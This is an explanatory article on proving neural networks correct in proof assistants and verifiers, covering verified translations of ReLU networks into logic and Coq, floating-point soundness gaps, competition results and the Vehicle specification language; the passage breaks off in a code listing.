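# Verifying neural networks in proof assistants, and proving the translations correct

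## Neural networks, proof assistants and the translations between them

Neural network verification means proving, rather than testing, that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some range. Most of this work uses network verifiers, automatic tools that take a network and a property and search for an input that violates the property. A smaller group of researchers uses proof assistants, programs in which a person or a script builds a proof and the machine checks every step. Neither kind of tool can reason about a network as a machine-learning library stores it. An algorithm, called a translation, first has to turn the network into linear constraints, a logical formula, or a definition in the proof assistant's language. If the translation changes the network's meaning, the resulting proof is about a different network, and the change can't be detected from the final answer.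 Researchers are therefore interested in verified translations, which come with a machine-checked proof that, for every input the translation accepts, the output means the same as the input or differs from it only in a safe direction.

### A network as a function

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer as a triple (A, b, f), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and f is an activation function. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), and the network computes the composition of its layers. Bollig takes the weights and biases to be rational numbers, which loses no generality in practice because every finite floating-point number is rational. In a ReLU network, each activation function is either the identity or ReLU, which applies max(0, x) to each component separately.

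Every ReLU network is a piecewise affine function: finitely many polyhedral regions cover the input space, and on each region the network equals an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. A toy network with one input and two hidden neurons already shows this:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Its first layer has weights 1 and 1, biases 0 and −1, and ReLU activation. Its second layer has weights 1 and −1, no bias, and identity activation, so the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The output is 0 for x ≤ 0, x between 0 and 1, and x − (x − 1) = 1 beyond 1. It never exceeds 1, so the property "the output is below 3/2" holds for every real x, with a margin of at least 1/2.

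A specification is such a property written in a formal language. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give the usual form in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*: for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the output N(x) satisfies the postcondition Q. For the toy network, P is always true and Q(y) is y < 3/2. The most familiar specification in practice is robustness, where P holds for all inputs within a small distance of a given input, such as a photograph, and Q requires nearly the same output for all of them.

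### What verifiers do and what proof assistants do

A network verifier works on the negation of the property, searching for an x that satisfies P(x) and violates Q(N(x)). If it finds one, it returns "sat" with the counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it returns "unsat", and the property holds.

Many verifiers work by computing bounds layer by layer. For the toy network on inputs from 0 to 2, plain interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the output, their difference, lies between −1 and 2. This does not settle whether the output stays below 3/2. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent when both depend on the same x. Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On a piece of width w the upper bound is at most 1 + w, so five pieces of width 0.4 suffice. The best tools also combine bounding and splitting,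 in far more refined forms and on GPUs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of this annual contest, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Bollig proves that the question is decidable for ReLU networks and linear specifications, so an algorithm can always settle it given enough time. However, the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and verifiers regularly run out of time.

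Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle, Lean and Agda can express nearly any mathematical statement, but they leave much of the search for a proof to the user. A typical proof assistant is built around a kernel, a comparatively small program that implements the basic rules of a logic and checks that each step of a proof applies one of them. Users seldom write these steps themselves and instead call tactics, programs that look for the steps and pass them to the kernel. A buggy tactic can fail or waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. Libraries supply existing theorems about real numbers, matrices or polyhedra. To prove the toy property, a user would split on the signs of x and x − 1 and call a linear-arithmetic tactic on each case, which takes a few lines. PVS, an older system long used in aerospace, departs from this design in that users must also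 trust its built-in decision procedures.

The two kinds of tool differ mainly in their trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. For a theorem in Coq or Lean, the trusted base is the kernel, the compiler and hardware underneath it, and the definitions in the theorem's statement, because a correct proof about a wrongly defined network is of little use. For a verifier, it is the entire program, including the parser, GPU code, search heuristics, and often a commercial optimisation package such as Gurobi.

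### From training code to the deployed program

A neural network changes form several times between training and a verifier's verdict. The developer trains it in a library such as PyTorch, then exports it to ONNX, the file format that verifiers read. The verifier parses this file together with a specification, usually written in the query language VNN-LIB, and builds its own internal constraints, which are what its verdict is about. The deployed program may run the original PyTorch model, the ONNX file through a runtime library, or compiled code that an optimiser has rearranged.

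Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and they note that no translation exists from the ONNX file back to the original. A more basic obstacle is that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what a file computes. Its documentation for convolution, an operation central to image networks, states only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other operators, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Without a formal definition, nobody can state the theorem that an exporter is correct, let alone prove it. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but it has not announced a release date.

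The specification language VNN-LIB had the same defect until recently. Version 1.0 had neither a formal syntax nor a semantics. As a result, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants of the language, and it was impossible to prove the correctness of the solvers that read queries, the tools that generate them or any transformation in between. Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025.

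The new version of VNN-LIB works around the lack of a formal semantics for ONNX by using an interface that Roy and colleagues call a network theory. Each instance of the interface must supply the numeric types, the set of values each type represents, a notion of model, and a function that maps each model to the mathematical function it computes. The meaning of a query depends only on this interface. Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, so it is now possible to prove theorems about VNN-LIB queries that hold for every instance. Proving a theorem about an actual ONNX file still requires an ONNX instance, which no one has written yet.

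Competitors adopted the new language quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest had a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support.

### When a translation is correct

The cleanest example of a correct translation takes ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic. Formulas of this logic combine inequalities between linear expressions with "not", "or" and "there exists", and all variables range over the real numbers. Bollig's translation builds, for each network N, a formula φ_N(x, y) such that, for all real vectors r and s,

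N(r) = s if and only if φ_N(r, s) is true.

That equivalence is the definition of correctness. The formula has exactly the input–output pairs of the network as its solutions.

The construction goes layer by layer. An identity layer becomes a list of equations, one per neuron, each setting an output equal to its weighted sum plus bias. A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output h becomes a choice: either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. To join two parts of a network, the formula asserts that some intermediate vector exists which is an output of the earlier part and an input of the later part. For the toy network the result, slightly tidied, is:

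```
there exist h1, h2 such that
  ((x ≤ 0  and h1 = 0)  or  (x > 0  and h1 = x))
  and ((x − 1 ≤ 0  and h2 = 0)  or  (x − 1 > 0  and h2 = x − 1))
  and y = h1 − h2
```

Bollig proves the equivalence by induction on the number of layers. In the notes, the single-layer case holds "by the very definitions". The inductive step uses the definition of composition, by which N maps r to s exactly when the earlier layers map r to some vector p and the last layer maps p to s. The proof takes half a page on paper, but a proof assistant requires the details left implicit there, such as matching dimensions and keeping track of variable names.

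The verifier adds the negated postcondition, y ≥ 3/2, and checks whether any real values satisfy all the constraints. The "there exist" can be dropped because a satisfiability check already searches over all the variables. This leaves a quantifier-free formula, which plain arithmetic can evaluate once the variables have values. Each ReLU has two possible cases, so together they give four. If x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, then y = 0. If x > 0 and x ≤ 1, then y = x, which is at most 1. No number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x > 1. If x > 0 and x > 1, then y = 1. None of these cases allows y ≥ 3/2, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds. With k ReLU neurons, this method may have to check up to 2^k cases, so verifiers often use something weaker than an exact formula.

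The weaker notion is over-approximation, in which the constraints must admit every pair (x, N(x)) but may also admit other pairs. An "unsat" answer still proves that the network satisfies the property. Every run of the network is a solution of the constraints, so if no solution satisfies P and violates Q, no run does either. A "sat" answer no longer proves a violation, because the network may never produce the pair that was found.

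When the toy network's input x ranges from 0 to 2, the first neuron's input is never negative, so h1 = x. A common relaxation replaces the second neuron's two cases with three inequalities, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x − 1 and h2 ≤ x/2, which form a triangle containing the neuron's true graph. They imply y ≤ 1, so the property follows without a case split. At x = 1, however, they also allow h2 = 1/2 and hence y = 1/2, although N(1) = 1. A verifier that relied on these constraints alone could not prove that N(1) exceeds 3/4.

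Whether a method over-approximates or under-approximates a network's outputs matters more than how tight the approximation is. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. This gives an under-approximation, which may miss outputs, and its developer describes the resulting "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

Specifications need the same care. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that a tool encodes as 0 or 1. To avoid a case split, the tool then relaxes the input to the whole interval from 0 to 1. A proof over the interval covers both real values, but the solver may return a counterexample such as 0.97, which corresponds to no real input.

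### Three grounds for trusting a translation

One way to trust a translation is to prove the translator correct once. This means proving that, for every network N that the translator T accepts, the solutions of T(N) are exactly the input–output pairs of N, or at least include them. The proof may take months, but afterwards no new network needs its own proof of the translation. A Coq development that turns ReLU networks into single piecewise affine functions uses this approach, as do verified compilers for ordinary programs.

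Another way is to leave the tool unproved and have it produce a certificate with each answer, which a separate, simpler program can check. For "sat" this is easy, since the counterexample is the certificate and the checker only has to run the network on it. For "unsat" the certificate has to show that no input is a counterexample, so both it and its checker are more complicated. Cordeiro and colleagues regard proving a whole verifier correct as often intractable, because developers optimise these programs for speed. They favour certificates because only the checker then needs a proof. The verifier Marabou can already produce such evidence. However, if the checker starts from the verifier's constraints rather than from the network file, it won't catch a mistake in building those constraints.

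Another option is to trust the code without a proof, as nearly everybody does. Testing and a good track record provide some evidence for that trust. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, is a verifier that its developers had a language model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write over two months. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the main track with no incorrect results, close behind the winner's 3,164. A record like that is good evidence that a verifier is reliable on problems resembling the benchmarks, but rather weak evidence that it will correctly handle the next kind of layer someone adds to the parser.

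### Documented faults in the unproved chain

The same contest shows how often trusted code goes wrong. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
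| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues counted wrong verdicts together with counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, so these counts are not counts of false proofs. Part of the total for Agate, an early prototype, comes from a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples out, so the tool may well have found a real violation and then written it out incorrectly. That is also a translation fault, but in the verifier's output rather than its input.

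False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, and an "unsat" answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a set of 200 vision-transformer problems, ACT answered "unsat" every time, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 of ACT's answers received full marks. They may all be right, but the scoring could not have detected any that were wrong.

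Two benchmarks address this blind spot. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU encodes random logical formulas as networks, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, so the correct answer to each problem is known from its construction. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that the standard search methods tend to miss. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only incorrect result in the main track was on this benchmark.

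There were earlier disagreements over what counts as a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes submitted counterexamples that left out the outputs or stated outputs different from those that ONNX Runtime, the reference software, computed from the same inputs. The organisers discarded the stated outputs and recomputed them.

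Earlier contests also allowed a counterexample to fall short of violating the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Suppose the toy specification were "the output is at most 1", which is true. A counterexample needs an output above 1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 2 would count as one even though its output is exactly 1. The 2026 rules check inputs exactly and no longer count such a near miss against a tool that returned "unsat". They do not penalise the near miss either, so two tools can still give opposite answers to a borderline question without either being penalised.

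The tolerance exists because computers round. Most verifiers use a real-valued semantics, which treats the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but deployed networks compute in floating point. The two give different results on the toy network when x = 16,777,218 in the usual 32-bit format. Numbers of that size are 2 apart, so x − 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule takes it down to 16,777,216. The program then outputs 2, while the exact answer is 1. The property "the output is below 3/2" is therefore false of the program, although it is true for every real number. On inputs between 0 and 2, rounding errors are around one ten-millionth, too small to exceed the property's margin of 1/2.

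An adversary can exploit rounding errors without absurd inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how Jia and Rinard devised a search for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had proved over the real numbers. They also describe how Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that any analysis that ignores rounding will miss.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that handles its own rounding errors carefully bounds the network's exact output, not the output that the deployed program computes. They constructed networks that detect the order and precision of operations in the deployment environment and behave accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks are deliberate attacks, they do not show that ordinary trained networks fail in this way, but they do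 show that "unsat" cannot be read as a statement about the running program.

There is also no single running program to reason about. Floating-point addition gives different results in different orders, and ONNX does not fix the order. Runtimes fuse layers and may pick a different convolution algorithm from one run to the next. Tools that verify ordinary software could in principle analyse the low-level code itself, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, its scale and complexity make this difficult. A proof that a translation into linear real arithmetic preserves meaning covers only exact numbers, so rounding stays in the trusted base until someone proves a separate bound on the error.

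## Translating a ReLU network into one piecewise affine function in Coq

Bollig's translation keeps a variable for every hidden neuron, but a translation can also eliminate the hidden neurons. Because a ReLU network is piecewise affine, a program can replace its layers with a list of regions and the affine map on each. In *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) wrote such a program in Coq (since renamed Rocq) and proved a correctness theorem for it there. The network, the translation and the resulting function are all Coq objects, so the theorem that connects them can be stated and checked in Coq.

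### Regions with a proof that they agree

In the Coq development, a linear constraint consists of a vector c and a number b, and a point x satisfies it if c · x ≤ b. A polyhedron is a finite list of constraints and contains the points that satisfy all of them. A piecewise affine function is a record with two fields. The first is a list of pieces (P, M, b), where P is a polyhedron, M a matrix and b a vector, and the function equals Mx + b on P. The second is a proof that the affine maps of any two pieces agree wherever their polyhedra overlap, a property Aleksandrov and Völlinger call univalence. Coq requires this proof to construct the record, so pieces that give different values at the same point cannot define a function.

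Univalence needs a proof because the constraints are non-strict (≤, never <), so neighbouring regions share their boundary. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose non-strict constraints to suit linear programming, and finitely many regions to suit the solvers that might later receive the result. These choices exclude a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, because the closed regions on either side both contain 0 and their maps disagree there. They also exclude a zigzag that repeats forever, which would need infinitely many pieces. Every continuous piecewise affine function with a finite subdivision can be represented, which covers much of current practice. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes how piecewise linear functions, above all ReLU, became the usual activation functions.

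The Coq record is more permissive than the textbook definition that Aleksandrov and Völlinger start from. There, regions may meet only along their boundaries and must together cover the function's domain. The record lets regions overlap anywhere, as long as their maps agree on the overlap, and has no separate domain for them to cover. To evaluate the function at x, the program searches the list for a polyhedron that contains x and applies the corresponding map. Univalence ensures that the order of the list doesn't affect the value. If no polyhedron contains x, the function has no value there, which matters for the final theorem.

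All the numbers are reals from Coq's standard library, not floats or rationals. This gives access to Coquelicot, a real analysis library that includes derivatives, and to lra, Coq's tactic for linear real arithmetic. It also means the theorem does not cover rounding errors.

### Assembling a layer

ReLU on a single number has two pieces. The map is 0 on the region x ≤ 0 and x on the region −x ≤ 0. Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove univalence in Coq by showing that the regions share only the point 0, where both maps give 0.

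A ReLU layer with n neurons applies this function to each coordinate separately. Writing down its regions by hand would be tedious, so Aleksandrov and Völlinger define an operator, concatenation, that runs two functions side by side:

(f ⊕ g)(u, v) = (f(u), g(v))

For each pair of a piece (P, M, b) of f and a piece (Q, K, d) of g, the result has one piece, whose polyhedron contains (u, v) exactly when P contains u and Q contains v. The program builds this polyhedron by padding each constraint of P and Q with zeros for the other polyhedron's coordinates. The new matrix has M and K as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, and the new vector stacks b on top of d.

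Concatenation preserves univalence. If (u, v) lies in two of the new polyhedra, then u lies in the two corresponding polyhedra of f and v in the two corresponding polyhedra of g. The maps of f agree at u and the maps of g agree at v, so the combined maps agree at (u, v). This argument is short on paper, but the Coq version needed much more groundwork. Aleksandrov and Völlinger first had to add column vectors and block matrices to Coquelicot, and their proof that concatenation computes the right values relies on many lemmas about how block matrices act on stacked vectors.

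A short recursive definition uses the operator to concatenate n copies of one-dimensional ReLU into a ReLU layer. For n = 2, the layer's regions are the four quadrants of the plane. The same method works for other activation functions that act on one number at a time and have few pieces. Aleksandrov and Völlinger did not construct pooling layers, which combine several neurons into one and are harder because their regions depend on several coordinates at once.

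### Composing two functions

The other operator joins layers in sequence. Let (P, M, b) be a piece of g, which runs first, and (Q, K, d) a piece of f, which runs second. The composite function uses both pieces when x lies in P and g(x) = Mx + b lies in Q, so the new region is the intersection of P with the preimage of Q under x ↦ Mx + b.

That preimage is a polyhedron too. If c · y ≤ e is one of the constraints of Q, substituting y = Mx + b and moving the constant to the right gives

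(cᵀM) x ≤ e − c · b,

which is a linear constraint on x. The program keeps the constraints of P, adds the rewritten constraints of Q, and attaches the map

K(Mx + b) + d = (KM)x + (Kb + d).

The program does this for every pair of pieces. If g has m pieces and f has n, the composite has mn pieces. Some of their regions may be empty because no point of P lands in Q, but the program keeps them in the list.

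The composite also satisfies univalence. Suppose x lies in two of its regions. The maps of g agree at x, so g(x) is a single point y. This y lies in both of the corresponding regions of f, and the maps of f agree at y. The Coq proof covers all f and g, so nobody has to compare the pieces of a particular network pair by pair. A user has to prove univalence by hand only when adding a new activation function.

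Aleksandrov and Völlinger also prove that the composite computes the right value. If g has the value y at x, and f has the value z at y, then the composite is defined at x and has the value z there.

### Four activation patterns, three pieces

The Coq model treats a layer's weights and its activation as separate layers, as PyTorch does. The toy network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is therefore written in Coq as an affine layer that sends x to (x, x − 1), a ReLU layer with two neurons, and an affine layer that subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Each affine layer needs one piece, whose region is the whole space. The ReLU layer has four pieces, so the composite has 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 pieces, one for each activation pattern. An activation pattern sets every neuron to either off (output 0) or on (output equal to input).

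Take the pattern with the first neuron off and the second on. In terms of the ReLU layer's inputs y1 and y2, its constraints are y1 ≤ 0 and −y2 ≤ 0. Substituting y1 = x and y2 = x − 1 turns them into x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −1. The first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs x − 1, so the network's output would be 0 − (x − 1) = 1 − x. The full list is:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Constraints | Output | Region |
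|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 | 0 | x ≤ 0 |
| on | off | −x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 | x | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0, −x ≤ −1 | 1 − x | empty |
| on | on | −x ≤ 0, −x ≤ −1 | 1 | x ≥ 1 |

The third pattern is impossible, so only three pieces contain any inputs. Neighbouring pieces meet at x = 0, where both give 0, and at x = 1, where both give 1.

The empty piece does not affect the result when Coq evaluates the function, because no input falls into it, but it can mislead someone who uses the list for other purposes. For example, the three nonempty pieces have slopes 0, 1 and 0, so the output never decreases as x grows. A program that read the slopes off the list would also find the −1 in the third row, and would have to show that its region is empty before drawing the same conclusion.

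### The theorem, and the condition attached to it

The translation, here written T, is a recursive function that starts at the front of the network:

- T(output layer) is the identity function.
- T(g followed by the rest) is T(rest) ∘ g, if g is piecewise affine and T(rest) succeeds.
- In every other case, T fails.

The network model also allows layers that apply an arbitrary Coq function, such as a sigmoid, and placeholder layers whose function is unknown. The translation fails on any network that contains either kind.

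For the networks it accepts, Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove the following theorem:

If T(N) = F and x lies in the domain of F, then F(x) = y if and only if N(x) = y.

Apart from the condition on x, this is the equivalence that Bollig proves for his formula. The proof is also by induction on the layers, although T removes the first layer at each step where Bollig removes the last. If the network is just an output layer, both sides are the identity. Otherwise N consists of a layer g followed by a shorter network N′, and F = F′ ∘ g with F′ = T(N′). Any x in the domain of F lies in one of the composite regions. A separate lemma in the development shows that composition only shrinks the regions of g, so x also lies in a region of g. By construction, g(x) lies in a region of F′, so the induction hypothesis gives F′(g(x)) = N′(g(x)). The left side is F(x) by the composition theorem, and the right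 side is N(x) by the definition of running a network.

The theorem is limited because it covers only inputs x in the domain of F. A broken translator that returned an empty list of pieces for every network would satisfy it, because there would be no x to check. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point this out and say that a further proof has to show that the regions cover every input of the network. Without this proof, a property that holds on every piece might still fail for the network. For example, if the regions missed the inputs between 5 and 6, the network could violate the property at 5.5, and checking the pieces would not reveal it.

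The missing proof that the regions cover every input looks easy for ReLU networks. The two half-lines of ReLU cover the whole line, and an affine layer accepts every input. By the theorems about concatenation and composition, the result has a value wherever its parts do. One more induction over the layers should then prove coverage. For the toy network, the table already shows that the regions cover the line. But the published theorem only gives equality on the domain of F, a limitation that matters to anyone who wants to use it in a safety argument.

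Each layer's type includes its input and output dimensions, so Coq rejects a network in which a layer with three outputs feeds a layer with two inputs. The types do not enforce a match within the final output layer, whose input and output dimensions can differ. A "customized identity function" called flex_dim_copy handles the copying there. The theorem takes the definition of running a network as given, so a reader who relies on the theorem has to check that this function does something sensible.

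### Handing the pieces to lra

To prove that the toy network's output stays below 3/2, a user can apply the theorem to replace N(x) with F(x) and then write out the pieces. The goal becomes:

```
forall x y : R,
  (  x <= 0 /\  x <=  1 /\ y = 0     ) \/
  ( -x <= 0 /\  x <=  1 /\ y = x     ) \/
  (  x <= 0 /\ -x <= -1 /\ y = 1 - x ) \/
  ( -x <= 0 /\ -x <= -1 /\ y = 1     )
  -> y < 3/2
```

The goal contains no matrices, layers or ReLUs, and a single call to lra proves it. The Rocq Prover manual describes lra as a decision procedure for linear arithmetic over the reals or rationals, so it should prove every true goal of this form, given enough time and memory.

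The lra tactic can treat each piece separately. Like a network verifier, it assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for a combination of the constraints that gives a contradiction. In the third piece, adding x ≤ 0 to −x ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1. These two constraints contradict each other even without the assumption that the conclusion is false, so lra also handles empty regions.

The proof doesn't depend on how lra searches for these combinations. In the tactic's source file, Coq's *Library Stdlib.micromega.Lra*, lra passes what it finds, called a witness, to a checker with its own soundness theorem. Coq then runs the checker, so the witness serves as a certificate.

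The translation, a proof of coverage and lra would together form a complete verifier for ReLU networks and linear specifications, with a trusted base of little beyond Coq and the definitions. Aleksandrov and Völlinger did not build this verifier. It still needs an encoding step that unfolds the list of pieces, multiplies out the matrices and turns vectors into named real variables, so that lra can be applied. They call such encodings the main benefit of having a single piecewise affine function, but leave them to future work, which they intend to start with lra and later extend to external solvers.

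### Why the list of regions explodes

Concatenation and composition both pair every piece of one function with every piece of the other. A layer with n ReLU neurons therefore has 2ⁿ pieces, and composing layers multiplies their counts, so a network with k ReLU neurons has 2ᵏ pieces however the neurons are arranged in layers. Ten neurons give 1,024 pieces, and twenty give 1,048,576, each with twenty constraints. The networks in ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 neurons each, so translating one would produce 2³⁰⁰ pieces, a 91-digit number.

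Most of these pieces can be empty. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 20 lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions. The translation would list more than a million pieces. Discarding the empty ones would help a great deal here, and it is feasible because linear programming can check whether a polyhedron is empty. In Coq, each deletion would also need a proof, which lra can produce, as it does for the third piece of the toy network.

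For deeper networks, pruning isn't enough. Consider the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into another copy of t produces two peaks where there was one, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks again. Ten copies in sequence use 20 neurons and have 1,024 genuine pieces between 0 and 1. The number of pieces grows exponentially with depth even after a perfect clean-up.

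The length of the cleaned-up list is also hard to predict. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) compare inequivalent definitions of a linear region from the literature and study how hard it is to count regions under each. They prove that counting is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They find that even approximating the count is hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

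Aleksandrov and Völlinger report no experiments on network size. Their example network has two inputs, one affine layer and two ReLU neurons, which makes four non-empty regions. Proof assistants had trouble with networks even without listing regions. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) note in *Vehicle* that most proof assistants use excessive memory to represent even very small networks, and that the Coq formalisations of the time handled just 10 or 20 nodes. A 20-node network would produce about a million pieces under this translation.

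Aleksandrov and Völlinger's suggestion to use Coq as a fallback when automatic verifiers fail is doubtful. Verifiers usually fail because a network is too large or has too many cases, and the translation makes this worse by listing every activation pattern in advance, regardless of the property. A verifier, by contrast, can often avoid splitting neurons into cases, as the triangle relaxation did for the toy network.

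The representation seems more promising for small networks and for properties that verifiers can't express. For instance, Coquelicot's derivatives would allow theorems about a network's gradient, which on each piece is the matrix of that piece's affine function. Aleksandrov and Völlinger also plan to use algorithms that work directly on polyhedra. Their main candidate is a local search by Vincent and Schwager, which starts in one region and moves across its boundaries into neighbouring ones. This search would visit only nonempty regions and could stop once it had covered the inputs in question.

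They also note that the network model is a plain sequence of layers, so it cannot represent branches that split and rejoin, or the loops of recurrent networks. They plan a more general model based on graphs, though they expect the sequential one to remain the better choice for feedforward networks. They want to add tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that machine-learning libraries use, and a library of activation functions that would reduce the work of proving univalence.

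### Getting a trained network into Coq

The theorem applies to a network already defined in Coq, but trained networks come as files from other software. Earlier Coq projects either did not prove the conversion from file to Coq correct or did not need it. In 2017, researchers proved in Coq that the training procedure of the perceptron, a classifier with a single neuron, converges. A 2019 project proved statistical bounds on how far a network's accuracy on new data can fall below its accuracy on the training data, and applied them to a digit classifier with ten hidden ReLU neurons. Its Coq model of a neural network was the only published one that Aleksandrov and Völlinger knew of, and it inspired their own. The 2019 model used its own floating-point numbers and supported only ReLU, and an unverified Python script copied the trained weights into it.

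Brucker and Stell's work in Isabelle handled the import more carefully. It reads networks from TensorFlow, and the user has to establish separately for each network that the import was correct. Aleksandrov and Völlinger wanted one proof covering all imports. In 2023 they were already working with a converter from ONNX files that Leo Gummersbach had developed in a bachelor's thesis. The converter was written mostly in Coq, and its core had been proved correct.

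Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2026) present the finished version of the converter in *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq* and describe it as the first formally verified network converter for any theorem prover. It covers the step before the translation into pieces, so a chain of proved steps can now run from the network file towards a list of regions. They say that it narrows the gap between the environment that runs a network and the one that verifies it. It doesn't close the gap, because ONNX lacks a formal semantics and the correctness theorem has to use a definition written for the purpose. If PyTorch or ONNX Runtime interprets an operator differently from that definition, the theorem still holds, but it no longer describes the network that runs.

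## Compiling one specification for a verifier and a proof assistant

Aleksandrov and Völlinger bring the whole network into Coq, where its size soon becomes the obstacle. Vehicle, a specification language with its own compiler, leaves the network in its file and translates only the property. The user writes the property once, and the compiler turns it into queries for the network verifier Marabou. Once Marabou has solved them, the compiler translates the property into a file that a proof assistant can import as a lemma. Daggitt and colleagues introduced Vehicle in 2022 with Agda as its only proof assistant. Networks rarely learn such properties from data alone, so later versions also produce a loss function that steers training towards networks that satisfy the property.

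### A car in a cross-wind

The running example adapts an older verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. An autonomous car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. At each time step the model updates four numbers, in this order:

```
wind      :=  wind + shift                (shift between -1 and 1)
position  :=  position + velocity + wind
sensor    :=  position + error            (error between -0.25 and 0.25)
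velocity  :=  velocity + controller(sensor, previous sensor)
```

All four start at zero, with the car in the middle of the road. The safety theorem is that the position stays between −3 and 3 after any number of steps, as long as the wind and the sensor stay within their limits.

The proof needs one fact about the controller. For all readings s (current) and r (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25,

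|controller(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25.

The condition looks odd, but it makes the car's history cancel out. Let p be the previous position and q the current one. Velocity and wind together have just moved the car by q − p, so without steering or a change in the wind it would next be at 2q − p. With both, it will be at

2q − p + controller(s, r) + shift.

By the condition, the controller's output is r − 2s plus some number smaller than 1.25 in size. Since s is q plus a sensor error and r is p plus another, p and q cancel in the sum. The remaining terms are less than 1.25 from the controller, at most 0.5 from the current sensor error (which counts twice), at most 0.25 from the previous one and at most 1 from the wind. Their total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road, its next reading is within 3.25, and the same argument applies again. In Agda the proof is an induction over the list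 of wind shifts and sensor errors.

The controller is a neural network, and it doesn't take readings in metres. Networks train best on normalised inputs, so the surrounding code first maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, using (s + 4)/8. In a 2025 account of Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues write such a program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where f is the network, e converts real-world quantities into its inputs, u converts its outputs back, and s is the rest of the system. They split a safety proof into three statements:

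- For every controller h, if h has the property Φ, the system s(h) is safe. For the car, Φ is the condition in metres.
- For every network g, if g has the property Ξ, then u ∘ g ∘ e has the property Φ. Here Ξ is a set of constraints on normalised numbers.
- The trained network f has the property Ξ.

Proof assistants are good at proving statements about whole systems and network verifiers at proving statements about one trained network, but neither is well suited to the statement that links Φ to Ξ. A verifier cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, which for an image means constraints on every pixel. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Users usually write the property separately for the training library, the verifier and the proof assistant, and check by eye that the versions agree.

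### From the specification to two queries

In Vehicle the car's specification is short. With the functions' type signatures left out and some names changed, it is:

```
@network
net : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale v   =  foreach i . (v ! i + 4) / 8
onRoad v  =  -3.25 <= v ! 0 <= 3.25  and  -3.25 <= v ! 1 <= 3.25
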